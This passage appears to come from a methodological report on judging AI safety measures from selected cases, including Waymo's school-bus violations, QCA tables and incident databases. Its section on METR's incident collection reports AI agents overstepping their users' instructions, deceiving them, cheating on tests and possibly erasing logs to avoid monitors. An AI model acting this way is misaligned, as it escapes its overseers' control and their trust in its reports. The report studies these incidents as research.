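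It is less clear that staff recognised the errors. Workers who weighed alarming calls against middling scores would investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, even if they never suspected a software error. The recalculated scores could also be misleading, because some records changed after the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led staff to update the records, a family could have a higher recalculated score partly because staff had investigated it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

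The researchers suggest that staff did well because they still heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the software existed. These explanations are plausible, but the study couldn't test them because every worker had the same access and the researchers could not vary it.

### Is Poland the opposite case?

Poland's job centres used to run software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but reportedly did so for well under 1% of people. This low rate does not by itself show that Poland's clerks deferred to the computer while Allegheny's staff used their own judgment.

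However, the percentages measure different things. Allegheny's override rate, about a third, is the share of calls with the most serious flag that workers closed anyway. The Polish figure is the share of all classifications that were corrected. A worker in Allegheny could disagree with a score of 12 without changing anything on the screen.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also knew which scores were wrong, which an override rate alone does not show. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Polish clerks changed 0.5% of classifications. They could have corrected up to half of the errors if 1% of classifications were wrong, but at most 2.5% of the errors if 20% were wrong. A fair comparison would need a blind second check of a random sample, like the one suggested earlier for the pharmacy, to show how often clerks had changed incorrect classifications.

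Even with that evidence, the two deployments would be a poor match because they differ in country, service, type of decision and what happens after a mistake. Gisselquist calls a comparison indeterminate when the outcome and several possible causes all differ, because it can't show which cause was responsible. Perhaps the Polish clerks had too little time, authority or independent information. Each of these may also help only when clerks have the other two, in which case comparing them one at a time would be misleading even with better-matched pairs.

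### Looking for combinations

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for finding combinations of conditions that tend to occur with an outcome. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed it in the 1980s for studies with too few cases for ordinary regression but enough to compare systematically. In its simplest form, the researcher codes every condition as present or absent in each case, lists the combinations, and removes any condition that makes no difference to the outcome.

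The eight deployments below are invented, and each has human review. Reviewers have "time" if they get at least two minutes per answer, "authority" if they can change an answer without asking anyone, and "expertise" if they are trained in the subject. Review "worked" if it stopped at least half of the harmful answers that reached the reviewers.

| Deployment | Time | Authority | Expertise | Review worked |
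|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | No | No | No | No |

Review worked only in deployments 1 and 2. The reviewers' expertise differed between the two, so the researcher drops that condition and concludes that review works when reviewers have both time and authority. An analysis that considered only time could easily miss the need for authority. It would show that review worked in half of the deployments with enough time and in none of the others, which might persuade an operator to hire more reviewers. The extra time would achieve nothing if those reviewers had no authority.

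The researcher has to assume that she coded everything correctly and that nothing outside the table determines the outcome. She also needs deployments that cover enough of the possible combinations of conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions make 8 combinations, but six make 64, so a study of 20 deployments would leave at least 44 combinations without a case. She would then have to decide whether to guess what would have happened in those combinations.

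### One miscoded deployment

Suppose review failed at deployment 5, but its staff seldom recorded harmful answers, so the researcher codes it as a success. Deployments 1 and 5 now both count as successes, and they share authority and expertise but differ in time. The analysis therefore adds a second recipe, in which authority and expertise are enough without time. An operator whose experts have ten seconds per answer would conclude that its users are safe. The table doesn't show the error, because no other deployment has deployment 5's combination of conditions.

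An error in coding a condition can have a different effect. At deployment 2, a written rule might require reviewers to consult a manager who in practice always agrees. If the researcher relies on the rule and codes authority as absent, deployment 2 has the same conditions as deployment 4 but the opposite outcome. This contradiction gives her a reason to check both deployments. If she doesn't, and treats the combination as a failure, deployment 1 is the only success left, and review seems to need expertise as well.

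Such errors are likely. The table has 32 entries, so even if each had only a 5% chance of being wrong, there would be an 81% chance of at least one mistake.

This fragility is the main criticism of QCA. The political scientist Simon Hug argued in 2013 that social scientists rarely have error-free measurements or causes that always produce the same effect, and used simulations to show how QCA's results break down without them. Other researchers found that small changes in the settings could alter the results, and Bear Braumoeller showed that even convincing findings may be due to chance. In the invented table, for example, if review worked in two of the eight deployments at random, those two would differ in only one condition 43% of the time, and so produce a recipe as simple as "time and authority". The chance of getting that particular recipe would be 1 in 28, so a researcher who predicted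 it in advance would have much better evidence than one who found it afterwards.

Defenders reply that critics simulate a mechanical procedure that no careful researcher would follow. QCA is supposed to accompany close knowledge of the cases, and a researcher who finds a contradiction should go back to her interviews and logs. She can also accept a recipe that holds in, say, 80% of the cases with that combination. This is a good answer to the error at deployment 2, which produced a contradiction, but not to the error at deployment 5, which produced none. The researcher can guard against hidden errors by changing each entry in turn and reporting which changes alter the recipe. She should then check those entries first, using process tracing. At deployment 5, she would look for answers that the reviewers had actually corrected.

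### Waymo and the school buses

Comparing a deployment with its own past avoids most differences between places. But the researcher has to assume that harm would have continued at the same rate (or along the same trend) without the safety measure, and that people kept counting harm the same way. Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, show how many things can undermine these assumptions.

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a fault appeared in software dated 20 August 2025, which the company deployed widely in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses. The new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove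 on. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall in December.

Austin ISD (2025), the city's main school district, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles, or 1.5 a week. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August and 14 November. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The fix did not end the violations, but the weekly rate fell by 62%, with five more in about 8.7 weeks.

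That estimate includes the Christmas holidays. If schools were closed for three of those weeks (an assumed figure), the drop is only 42%. Excluding those weeks also makes chance a more plausible explanation. If the violation rate had not changed, the probability of five or fewer of the 24 violations occurring in the later period would be 3% with all weeks included and 19% without those three. Waymo also acted after an unusually bad autumn, so regression to the mean may account for part of the improvement.

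The fault's history would allow a better test than a single comparison before and after the fix. If the fault caused most of the violations, the violation rate should have been low until mid-September, risen when the faulty software arrived, and fallen in November. Few other causes would match those dates. But Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations are not among them. Some of the rest may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause that the fix was not meant to address.

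Even a clear drop in November would not show which change caused it, because the same release included other improvements to how the cars behave around stopped school buses.

### What the counts leave out

A count of violations means little without the number of times Waymo cars encountered a stopped school bus. If these encounters doubled after the fix because Waymo put more cars on the road, the 62% fall in violations per week would be an 81% fall per encounter. If encounters halved, it would be a 24% fall.

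Miles driven are a weaker substitute, since a car driving at midnight adds miles but meets no school buses. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, but that figure covered the whole fleet, not just Austin on school mornings. In December, NHTSA requested more useful data in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version it was running during each incident.

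Both sides have compared the cars with human drivers, but their arguments are weakened by not knowing how many school bus encounters produced the violations. Waymo said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide and do better than people, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Invented encounter numbers show how Waymo's 24 violations could support either side. If human drivers committed 10,000 violations in 5 million encounters, their rate would be 0.2%. Waymo's rate would be more than twice as high if its 24 violations came from 5,000 encounters, but about a quarter of the human rate if they came from 50,000.

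A police official for the school district made the opposite comparison in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. He said that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This compares individual drivers with a whole fleet, which probably meets far more buses than any one commuter. Still, he has a point, because a ticket may change one person's behaviour, whereas a fault in shared software recurs in every car until the company fixes it.

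The number of violations counted also depends on who looks for them. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers hadn't told the district about the violations, which staff discovered by reviewing camera footage after a similar incident in Atlanta. Published totals also vary. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 for Austin two weeks after the district had announced 24.

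Data on human drivers' violations could help with one of these problems, because the same cameras recorded them on the same days as Waymo's. If the district published weekly totals for both, researchers could see whether Waymo's violations fell relative to human drivers'. This comparison would account for school holidays and broken cameras, but not for growth in Waymo's fleet.

### A human who gave the wrong answer

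One of the later violations shows why researchers need to examine the cases behind a count. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

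The fix was for cars that drove on because they thought they were blocking a bus. This car stopped and asked for help, and the human check seems to have failed instead. A before-and-after count would still treat the incident as a violation that the fix failed to prevent. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

The incident is also a reason not to generalise from Allegheny, where staff often made up for the software's mistakes. In Austin, a person apparently turned a cautious stop into a violation. The NTSB has not said how clearly the remote worker could see the bus or how much time the worker had to reply. One wrong answer also cannot show whether remote help makes the cars safer overall. To judge that, investigators would need to know how many such questions remote workers answer and how often they are wrong in each direction.

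### What the regulators have found

The violations continued into the spring. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added an incident on 25 March to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

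NHTSA's statement is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but it does not show that the fix had no effect, because the period after the fix may be much longer than the period before it. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in the 10 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, 60% of incidents would come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by 70%. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo because the total number of incidents is confidential in the regulator's filing, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

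Waymo's claim has a similar weakness. Citations depend on cameras, police and whether schools are open, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

### Building a comparison group

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if the researcher can also see what happened in deployments without the safety measure. Often no single deployment is similar enough, but she may be able to combine several into a synthetic control, a weighted average that followed the same path as the deployment being studied before the measure was introduced.

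In the invented table below, a pharmacy introduces review in month 4, and two others never do. The figures are dangerous answers per 100,000.

| Month | Pharmacy that adds review | Pharmacy X | Pharmacy Y | Half X, half Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 28 | 24 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| 4 | 20 | 36 | 28 | 32 |

The average of X and Y matches the first pharmacy exactly for three months, although neither resembles it individually. In month 4 the average rises to 32, while the pharmacy with review falls to 20. The estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 12, whereas the researcher would get 8 by comparing only that pharmacy's months 3 and 4. She has to assume that the match would have continued without review and that nothing else changed at just one of the pharmacies.

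Three months are far too few to justify this, since a weighted average can match a short record by luck. The researcher needs a long record from before the change, the same counting method everywhere, and comparison deployments that the measure did not reach. She can test the result by pretending in turn that each comparison deployment had introduced review. If several show a gap as large as 12, the real estimate isn't convincing. With 19 comparison deployments, the strongest possible result is that the real gap is the largest of 20, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if all 20 were equally likely to have the largest gap.

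Synthetic control could suit a company that runs similar chatbots in 20 countries and adds human review in one. It doesn't work for the Waymo comparison, because every affected car, in Atlanta as well as Austin, received the fix within two weeks.

### Staged rollouts

An operator can strengthen all of these comparisons by introducing a safety measure in stages. Researchers can pair sites still waiting for the measure with similar sites that already have it, or use the waiting sites to build a synthetic control. In a before-and-after study, having several starting dates makes coincidence a less likely explanation. If a site's largest monthly fall in harm were equally likely to come in any of 12 months, there would be a 1 in 12 chance of it coming in the month the measure arrived. The chance of this happening at all three of three independent sites with different starting dates would be about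 1 in 1,700.

Introducing changes in stages can also fill gaps in a qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) table. If some sites start by giving reviewers more time and others start by giving them more authority, researchers can observe each condition alone before observing both together.

The order in which sites adopt the measure can bias the comparison. If managers start with their best-run sites, those sites may improve faster for other reasons. If they start with the worst, regression to the mean will make the measure look better than it is. Choosing the order by lot avoids both problems and makes the rollout a randomised trial, though a small one if there are few sites.

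Waymo already had a short staged rollout between 5 and 17 November, when some cars had the fix and others did not, on the same roads and in the same school weeks. The district counted five violations after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but some of those cars may still have been running the old software. Investigators could check this with the version data that NHTSA requested. There would probably still be too few violations to compare the two groups, since about three would be expected in 13 days at the earlier rate.

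Longer stages would have produced more evidence but exposed children to the unfixed cars for longer. Waymo could instead have counted milder, more frequent events, such as cars that began to move while the stop arm was out and then stopped again. It could also have replayed recorded bus encounters through both versions of the software, which puts no child at risk but cannot fully show how other road users would have reacted.

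## How far do findings from selected cases apply to other deployments?

A longer staged rollout in Austin could have shown whether Waymo's fix worked on Austin's streets that November. Anyone applying that result to another city, or to another company with different cars, would still need a reason to expect the same outcome. The strength of that reason depends partly on how researchers came to study the case, and they often hear about an AI deployment because something went wrong there.

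### Studying only the failures

Of 1,000 hypothetical chatbot deployments, 800 have a certain safety measure, and 2% of those (16) have a serious failure within a year. The other 200 lack the measure, and 6% of them (12) fail. Deployments with the measure fail a third as often as those without it. But a researcher who studies only the 28 deployments that failed will find the measure in 16 of them, or 57%, and could easily conclude that it does nothing or even causes failures.

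She can avoid that mistake by finding out how common the measure is. Deployments with the measure outnumber those without it by 4 to 1 among all 1,000, but by only 1.33 to 1 among the failures. Dividing 1.33 by 4 gives one third, so deployments with the measure fail at one third the rate of those without it.

This correction fails when firms with the measure report a different share of their failures than firms without it. Firms that install safety measures probably also watch their systems more closely. Suppose they report 80% of their failures and the other firms report 20%. On average, 12.8 failures with the measure and 2.4 without it become known, so 84% of known failures now come from firms with the measure. The same calculation then gives 5.33 / 4, or 1.33, which makes a measure that cuts failures by two thirds appear to increase them by a third.

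*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gave political scientists the classic example of choosing cases by their outcome. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries grew so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had repressed or co-opted organised labour, so many scholars concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (the harshest repression) and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression explained only 7% of the variation in growth, and harsher repression went with slightly slower growth.

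Choosing cases by something related to the outcome can mislead in the same way. Among East Asian countries alone, repression explained 56% of the variation in growth. Specialists had chosen those countries for their region, but in effect they had chosen fast growers, since East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 1.0% in Africa. Researchers who studied the AI companies with the best reputations for safety could make the same error, even if they hadn't looked at the companies' incident records first. Geddes did not claim to have shown that repression has no effect, since her test left out other causes of growth.

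Researchers should worry about selection bias even if they do not want to generalise, for reasons that *Insights and Pitfalls* discusses. A researcher who wants to explain only the 28 failures, and finds that the measure was in place at 16 of them, may wrongly blame it for those 16.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues' *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) also has Geddes's problem. They study the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find pressure to deliver, a habit of treating past luck as proof of safety, warnings that never reached the people in charge, and regulators too close to the industry. They argue that AI developers now show all four. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how these dynamics operate but not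 how often they end in failure.

But they also argue that AI companies may be "structurally predisposed" to drift towards failure, which is a claim about likelihood. They cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered. That makes it more likely that AI companies have them too. It also makes the dynamics a poor guide to which companies will have an accident, because many companies in those industries presumably had them without a disaster.

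### What failures can still show

Researchers can test whether a condition is necessary for failure without studying successful deployments, because the claim is only about failures. For example, any one of the 16 failures that occurred with the measure in place refutes the claim that serious failures happen only where the measure is absent.

Confirming such a claim is harder. If 20 randomly chosen failures all happened without independent review, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 86% of failures in the population they were drawn from did too. But published failures are not a random sample. A condition can also be necessary but trivial, as electricity is for every chatbot failure. To learn whether a lack of independent review is worth correcting, the researcher has to know how many trouble-free deployments also lack it.

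Even critics of choosing cases by their outcome accept that failures are useful for working out how something happened. Suppose the logs from one failure show that a filter timed out under heavy traffic and let every answer through. That explanation doesn't depend on how many other failures went unreported. The logs can't show how many failures happen this way, but any operator with the same filter has reason to check what it does under heavy traffic.

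### How an event becomes a case

Before an outsider can study a failure in depth, someone has to notice it, record it and disclose it. Then a journalist or a database usually has to cover it, and the company has to let investigators in. If half of the failures that reach each of these five steps get through it, about 3% get through all five. Small differences between deployments also compound. If failures at deployments with a safety measure are 25% more likely than others to get through each step, they are about three times as likely to get through all five. That would almost exactly hide the benefit of a measure that cuts failures to a third.

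*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on how incidents are detected, drawn from Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services, and automatic monitors caught the rest. The monitors for AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%. Chen and colleagues point out that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service.

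*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automatic detection. It probably is, but it doesn't measure how much goes unnoticed, because the records contain only incidents that a person or a monitor caught. Most of these incidents were also easy for customers to notice. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely involved bad output, and the rest were mainly slow or failed services. Bad output can be harder to notice, since a parent who receives a plausible but wrong dose from a chatbot may never find out.

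Companies that look harder for problems find more of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that this makes the figures OpenAI and Anthropic disclose on violations inconsistent over time. Harms that develop slowly are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

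### What counts as an incident

Whether people record an event depends partly on their definition. The table draws on the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository are public collections, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs its own monitor.

| Definition | Does it include events that only nearly caused harm? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
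| AI Incident Database | Yes | None on severity; an allegation is enough |
| AIAAIC Repository | Yes | The event must be sudden and become public |
| OECD, "AI incident" | No | None on severity, and it includes breaches of rights |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | Mostly death and other serious harm, plus breaches of fundamental rights law |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Covers only the most advanced ("frontier") models |

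If the invented pharmacist changes a chatbot's 50 milligrams to 5 before the customer sees it, the safety measure has worked, but only the first definition clearly covers the event. A collection that leaves out such near misses therefore omits many of a measure's successes while keeping its failures. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously and without blame.

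### What public databases contain

Public databases depend heavily on news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the published stories to the AI Incident Database, nearly all of them in English. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of how much attention it received. One prolific submitter described stopping the search when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

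Recorded incidents are unevenly distributed across countries and companies. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the United States accounts for 46.9% of the incidents in the AIAAIC Repository and China for 5.9%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI may have had more failures than most companies, but its hundreds of millions of users and extensive press coverage could also have raised its count.

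Counts can also change when harm does not. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate what goes into a count, which can be written as:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

If use of a system doubles and the chance of recording a harm rises by 50%, the number of recorded harms triples even though the system is as dangerous as before.

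Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase must come from three records that each summarise many conversations, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. OpenAI's decision to publish a figure probably raised the count far more than any change in its chatbot did.

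A falling count can be just as misleading. Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, describes how reported cases dropped during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa because frightened communities had chased health workers away and sick people were avoiding the clinics. International experts took the drop to mean that the outbreak was under control.

Researchers can look for cases outside the databases. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) developed a way to search public sources for AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, because they considered existing incident monitoring ineffective at finding them. Such searches can only find cases that left some public trace. Studying a case in detail usually also requires the company's consent, and the company may set limits. OpenAI, for example, chose the dates that outside investigators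 of the Hugging Face attack could examine.

### The 44 incidents that METR collected

METR gathered 44 incidents for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. In each one, an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the incidents came from.

| Source | Incidents | How METR obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | It picked the most interesting after a quick review of cheating, which included more than 100 solutions |
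| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident with enough detail |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Anthropic's documents supplied seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's. This is poor evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave more, because a company that published nothing would have supplied no incidents. Similarly, thirteen incidents involved Claude Mythos Preview and only one involved Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic may have described more of what Mythos Preview did.

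None of the agents in the 44 incidents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That seems right for these incidents, but an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear among them. Suppose 10% of all such incidents involve successful erasure. A random sample of 44 would then have about a 1% chance of including none of those cases. If erasure makes an incident only a twentieth as likely to come to light, that chance rises to 78%. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

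The collection is good evidence that agents from more than one developer sometimes knowingly overstep their instructions. METR believes that most of the 24 publicly described incidents happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overstepped and deceived. The Decoder concluded from the collection that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off, which doesn't require a representative sample.

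Estimating how often AI agents take unsanctioned actions requires a count of the occasions when they could have done so. The UK AI Security Institute had that count for its July 2026 tests, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026). That is 8%, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 15%, but the estimate applies only to the tasks and models in those tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid use theories of crime and deviance to examine 18 other incidents from 2026. They acknowledge that disclosure determined which incidents they could see, and claim only that the theories are plausible for AI agents.

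### Who has to report

Legal reporting duties could make knowledge of incidents depend less on what companies choose to disclose, but so far these duties are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A separate duty to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities does not yet apply. When it does, the deadlines will be 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

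California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
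- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under this law, a pharmacy would not have to report an incident in which its chatbot caused one customer to be poisoned. Nearly all the 2026 incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied also appear to fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, although some involved attacks on real companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition.

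Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or even encouraged reports specifically about AI incidents. The findings in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) are slightly more encouraging, perhaps because it counts broader rules. Of its 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 27 describe a provision that requires or recommends some form of reporting, and 78 confirm that no rule exists.

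Even where companies must report, outside researchers may learn little. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's rules don't make anyone responsible for combining or publishing the reports, and neither California's nor New York's law requires public disclosure. A regulator might eventually have a much more representative sample of failures than any database, while researchers still rely on news coverage.

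### Would a review that worked at one company work at another?

Researchers can sometimes generalise from a case without a representative sample. In an invented example, a developer called Alder has a review team that tests every new model for two weeks and can delay its release. In one year the team found dangerous faults in 3 of 12 models, which Alder fixed before launch. Another developer, Birch, is deciding whether to copy the review.

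The methodologist Robert Yin distinguishes generalising from a sample to a population from generalising from a case to a theory. Alder is a sample of one, so Birch can't use it to predict an average result. But Alder's experience can support a theory, such as the idea that review prevents harm when reviewers test the version that will launch and can delay it without asking the people responsible for the launch date. People can then use the theory to predict how well review will work at other companies. If Birch's reviewers answer to the head of product, for example, review should work badly there. However, one case usually fits several theories, and Alder may just have had unusually talented reviewers.

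How much Birch should learn from Alder's success also depends on how surprising that success was, which is the reasoning behind most-likely and least-likely cases. Bennett argues that the best reason to widen a theory's scope is a case where the theory only weakly predicted the result, its rivals strongly predicted the opposite, and the theory was right. If Alder had plenty of money, no close competitor and a cautious chief executive, almost any theory would have predicted success. If Alder was behind a rival and paid bonuses for launching on time, its success would give Birch more reason to expect the review to work under pressure.

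Birch can get more specific guidance from a known mechanism. How widely an explanation applies depends on how common its enabling conditions are. In one of Bennett's examples, a voter backs a candidate because she is his sister-in-law, which is a convincing explanation but applies to hardly anyone else. In the other, Charles Darwin studied a few species of birds, but his theory applies to all living things because they all reproduce, vary and face selection.

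Bennett also gives a medical example. In 2012, doctors treated Emily Whitehead, a girl with leukaemia, by altering some of her immune cells to attack the cancer. She developed a life-threatening fever, and tests showed that one inflammatory protein had reached 1,000 times its normal level. A drug that blocks the protein saved her. Only a handful of patients had received the treatment by then, too few for firm statistics. But the doctors knew why she had nearly died, which gave them a reason to expect the drug to help other patients with the same reaction.

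The review at Alder worked because reviewers received the final version, tested it for the right faults, found some, and delayed the launch while engineers fixed them. Birch can ask which of these steps would fail in its own offices. Some testers sensed a problem with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its release, but managers launched it anyway. A longer test would not have helped much if managers were still free to discount the result.

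The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term "support factors" for the other conditions a cause needs to work. These are easy to overlook in a successful case because they were all present.

| What the review needs | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The version that will launch | Reviewers receive it | Reviewers receive it |
| Enough time | Two weeks | Two days |
| Knowledge of likely faults | Experienced reviewers | Experienced reviewers |
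| Authority to delay | Reviewers can delay a launch | Only the head of product can |

Birch has two of the four support factors, so copying Alder's written procedure would probably achieve little. Birch might not need a full two weeks if it can automate some tests, but it would need to give someone outside the product team the authority to delay a launch. If Birch didn't check which factors it had, it could easily be too optimistic. Even if each factor had an 80% chance of being present, independently of the others, the chance of having all four would be only 41%.

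The size of the benefit can differ too. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious faults and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of Alder's faults are obvious, its review catches 80% of all faults. If only 20% of Birch's are obvious, an equally good review catches 50%. Birch can use Alder's results to estimate its own catch rate only if Alder reports them separately for each kind of fault and Birch knows roughly what share of its own faults are obvious.

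### How long a finding lasts

A finding about Alder's review may no longer hold a year later, even at Alder. If a company releases a new model every three months, and each release has a 20% chance of making a finding wrong, the finding has a 41% chance of still being true after one year and a 17% chance after two.

| Chance that each new model overturns the finding | Still true after 4 releases | Still true after 8 releases |
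|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |

These probabilities are invented, and findings usually become outdated gradually. But findings about a model's behaviour probably belong near the bottom of the table. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity incident, for example, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5 did. A filter's catch rate may change almost as quickly, especially if users find new ways around it.

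Findings about organisations probably last longer. The accidents that Barkett and colleagues studied happened over four decades, and in all of them managers overrode warnings or never received them. But AI could make these findings outdated sooner too. For example, advice about how many answers a human reviewer can read in an hour becomes irrelevant once an AI monitor does most of the reading.

Monitoring figures also become outdated. The number of generative AI incidents at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the 38.3% that people reported may mostly reflect the first year of a new kind of product. Incident categories can become outdated too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on AI methods that predate today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

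Researchers can make findings last longer by separating the parts that depend on the model from the parts that don't. The pharmacy might record that its pharmacist catches most wrong doses when she has at least two minutes per answer and the errors resemble those of the current model. After each model update, it could slip another set of wrong doses into her queue to check the second condition. It would have to repeat the whole study only if her catch rate changed. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat earlier successful deployments as precedent rather than proof and gather new safety evidence for each generation of models.

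### Making selected cases more useful

Researchers should first state the population to which they think their finding applies. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that requires precision: among a given group with a given exposure, how many harmful events happen in a given period? For the pharmacy, the question might be how many wrong doses a year are taken by British customers who ask a chatbot about a medicine. Readers can then judge whether a study of American hospitals is relevant. If the plausible answers differ by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

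Researchers can also set their selection rules before they look at the cases. METR's 18 most interesting examples of cheating showed what agents can do, but because they were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate what share of the 100 or more cheating solutions involved deception. If METR had also drawn 18 of those solutions at random, it could have estimated that share, though only to within about 20 percentage points.

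Published results should include the number of operators that refused access. If a researcher asks 40 operators, 10 agree, and human review works at 8 of those 10, the success rate among the operators studied is 80%. Review might work at none of the 30 that refused, or at all of them, so the rate across all 40 could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. If 36 had agreed and review had worked at 29 of them, the range would be 73% to 83%. The researcher can narrow the first range by asking the operators that refused for a few basic numbers, such as how many answers they review.

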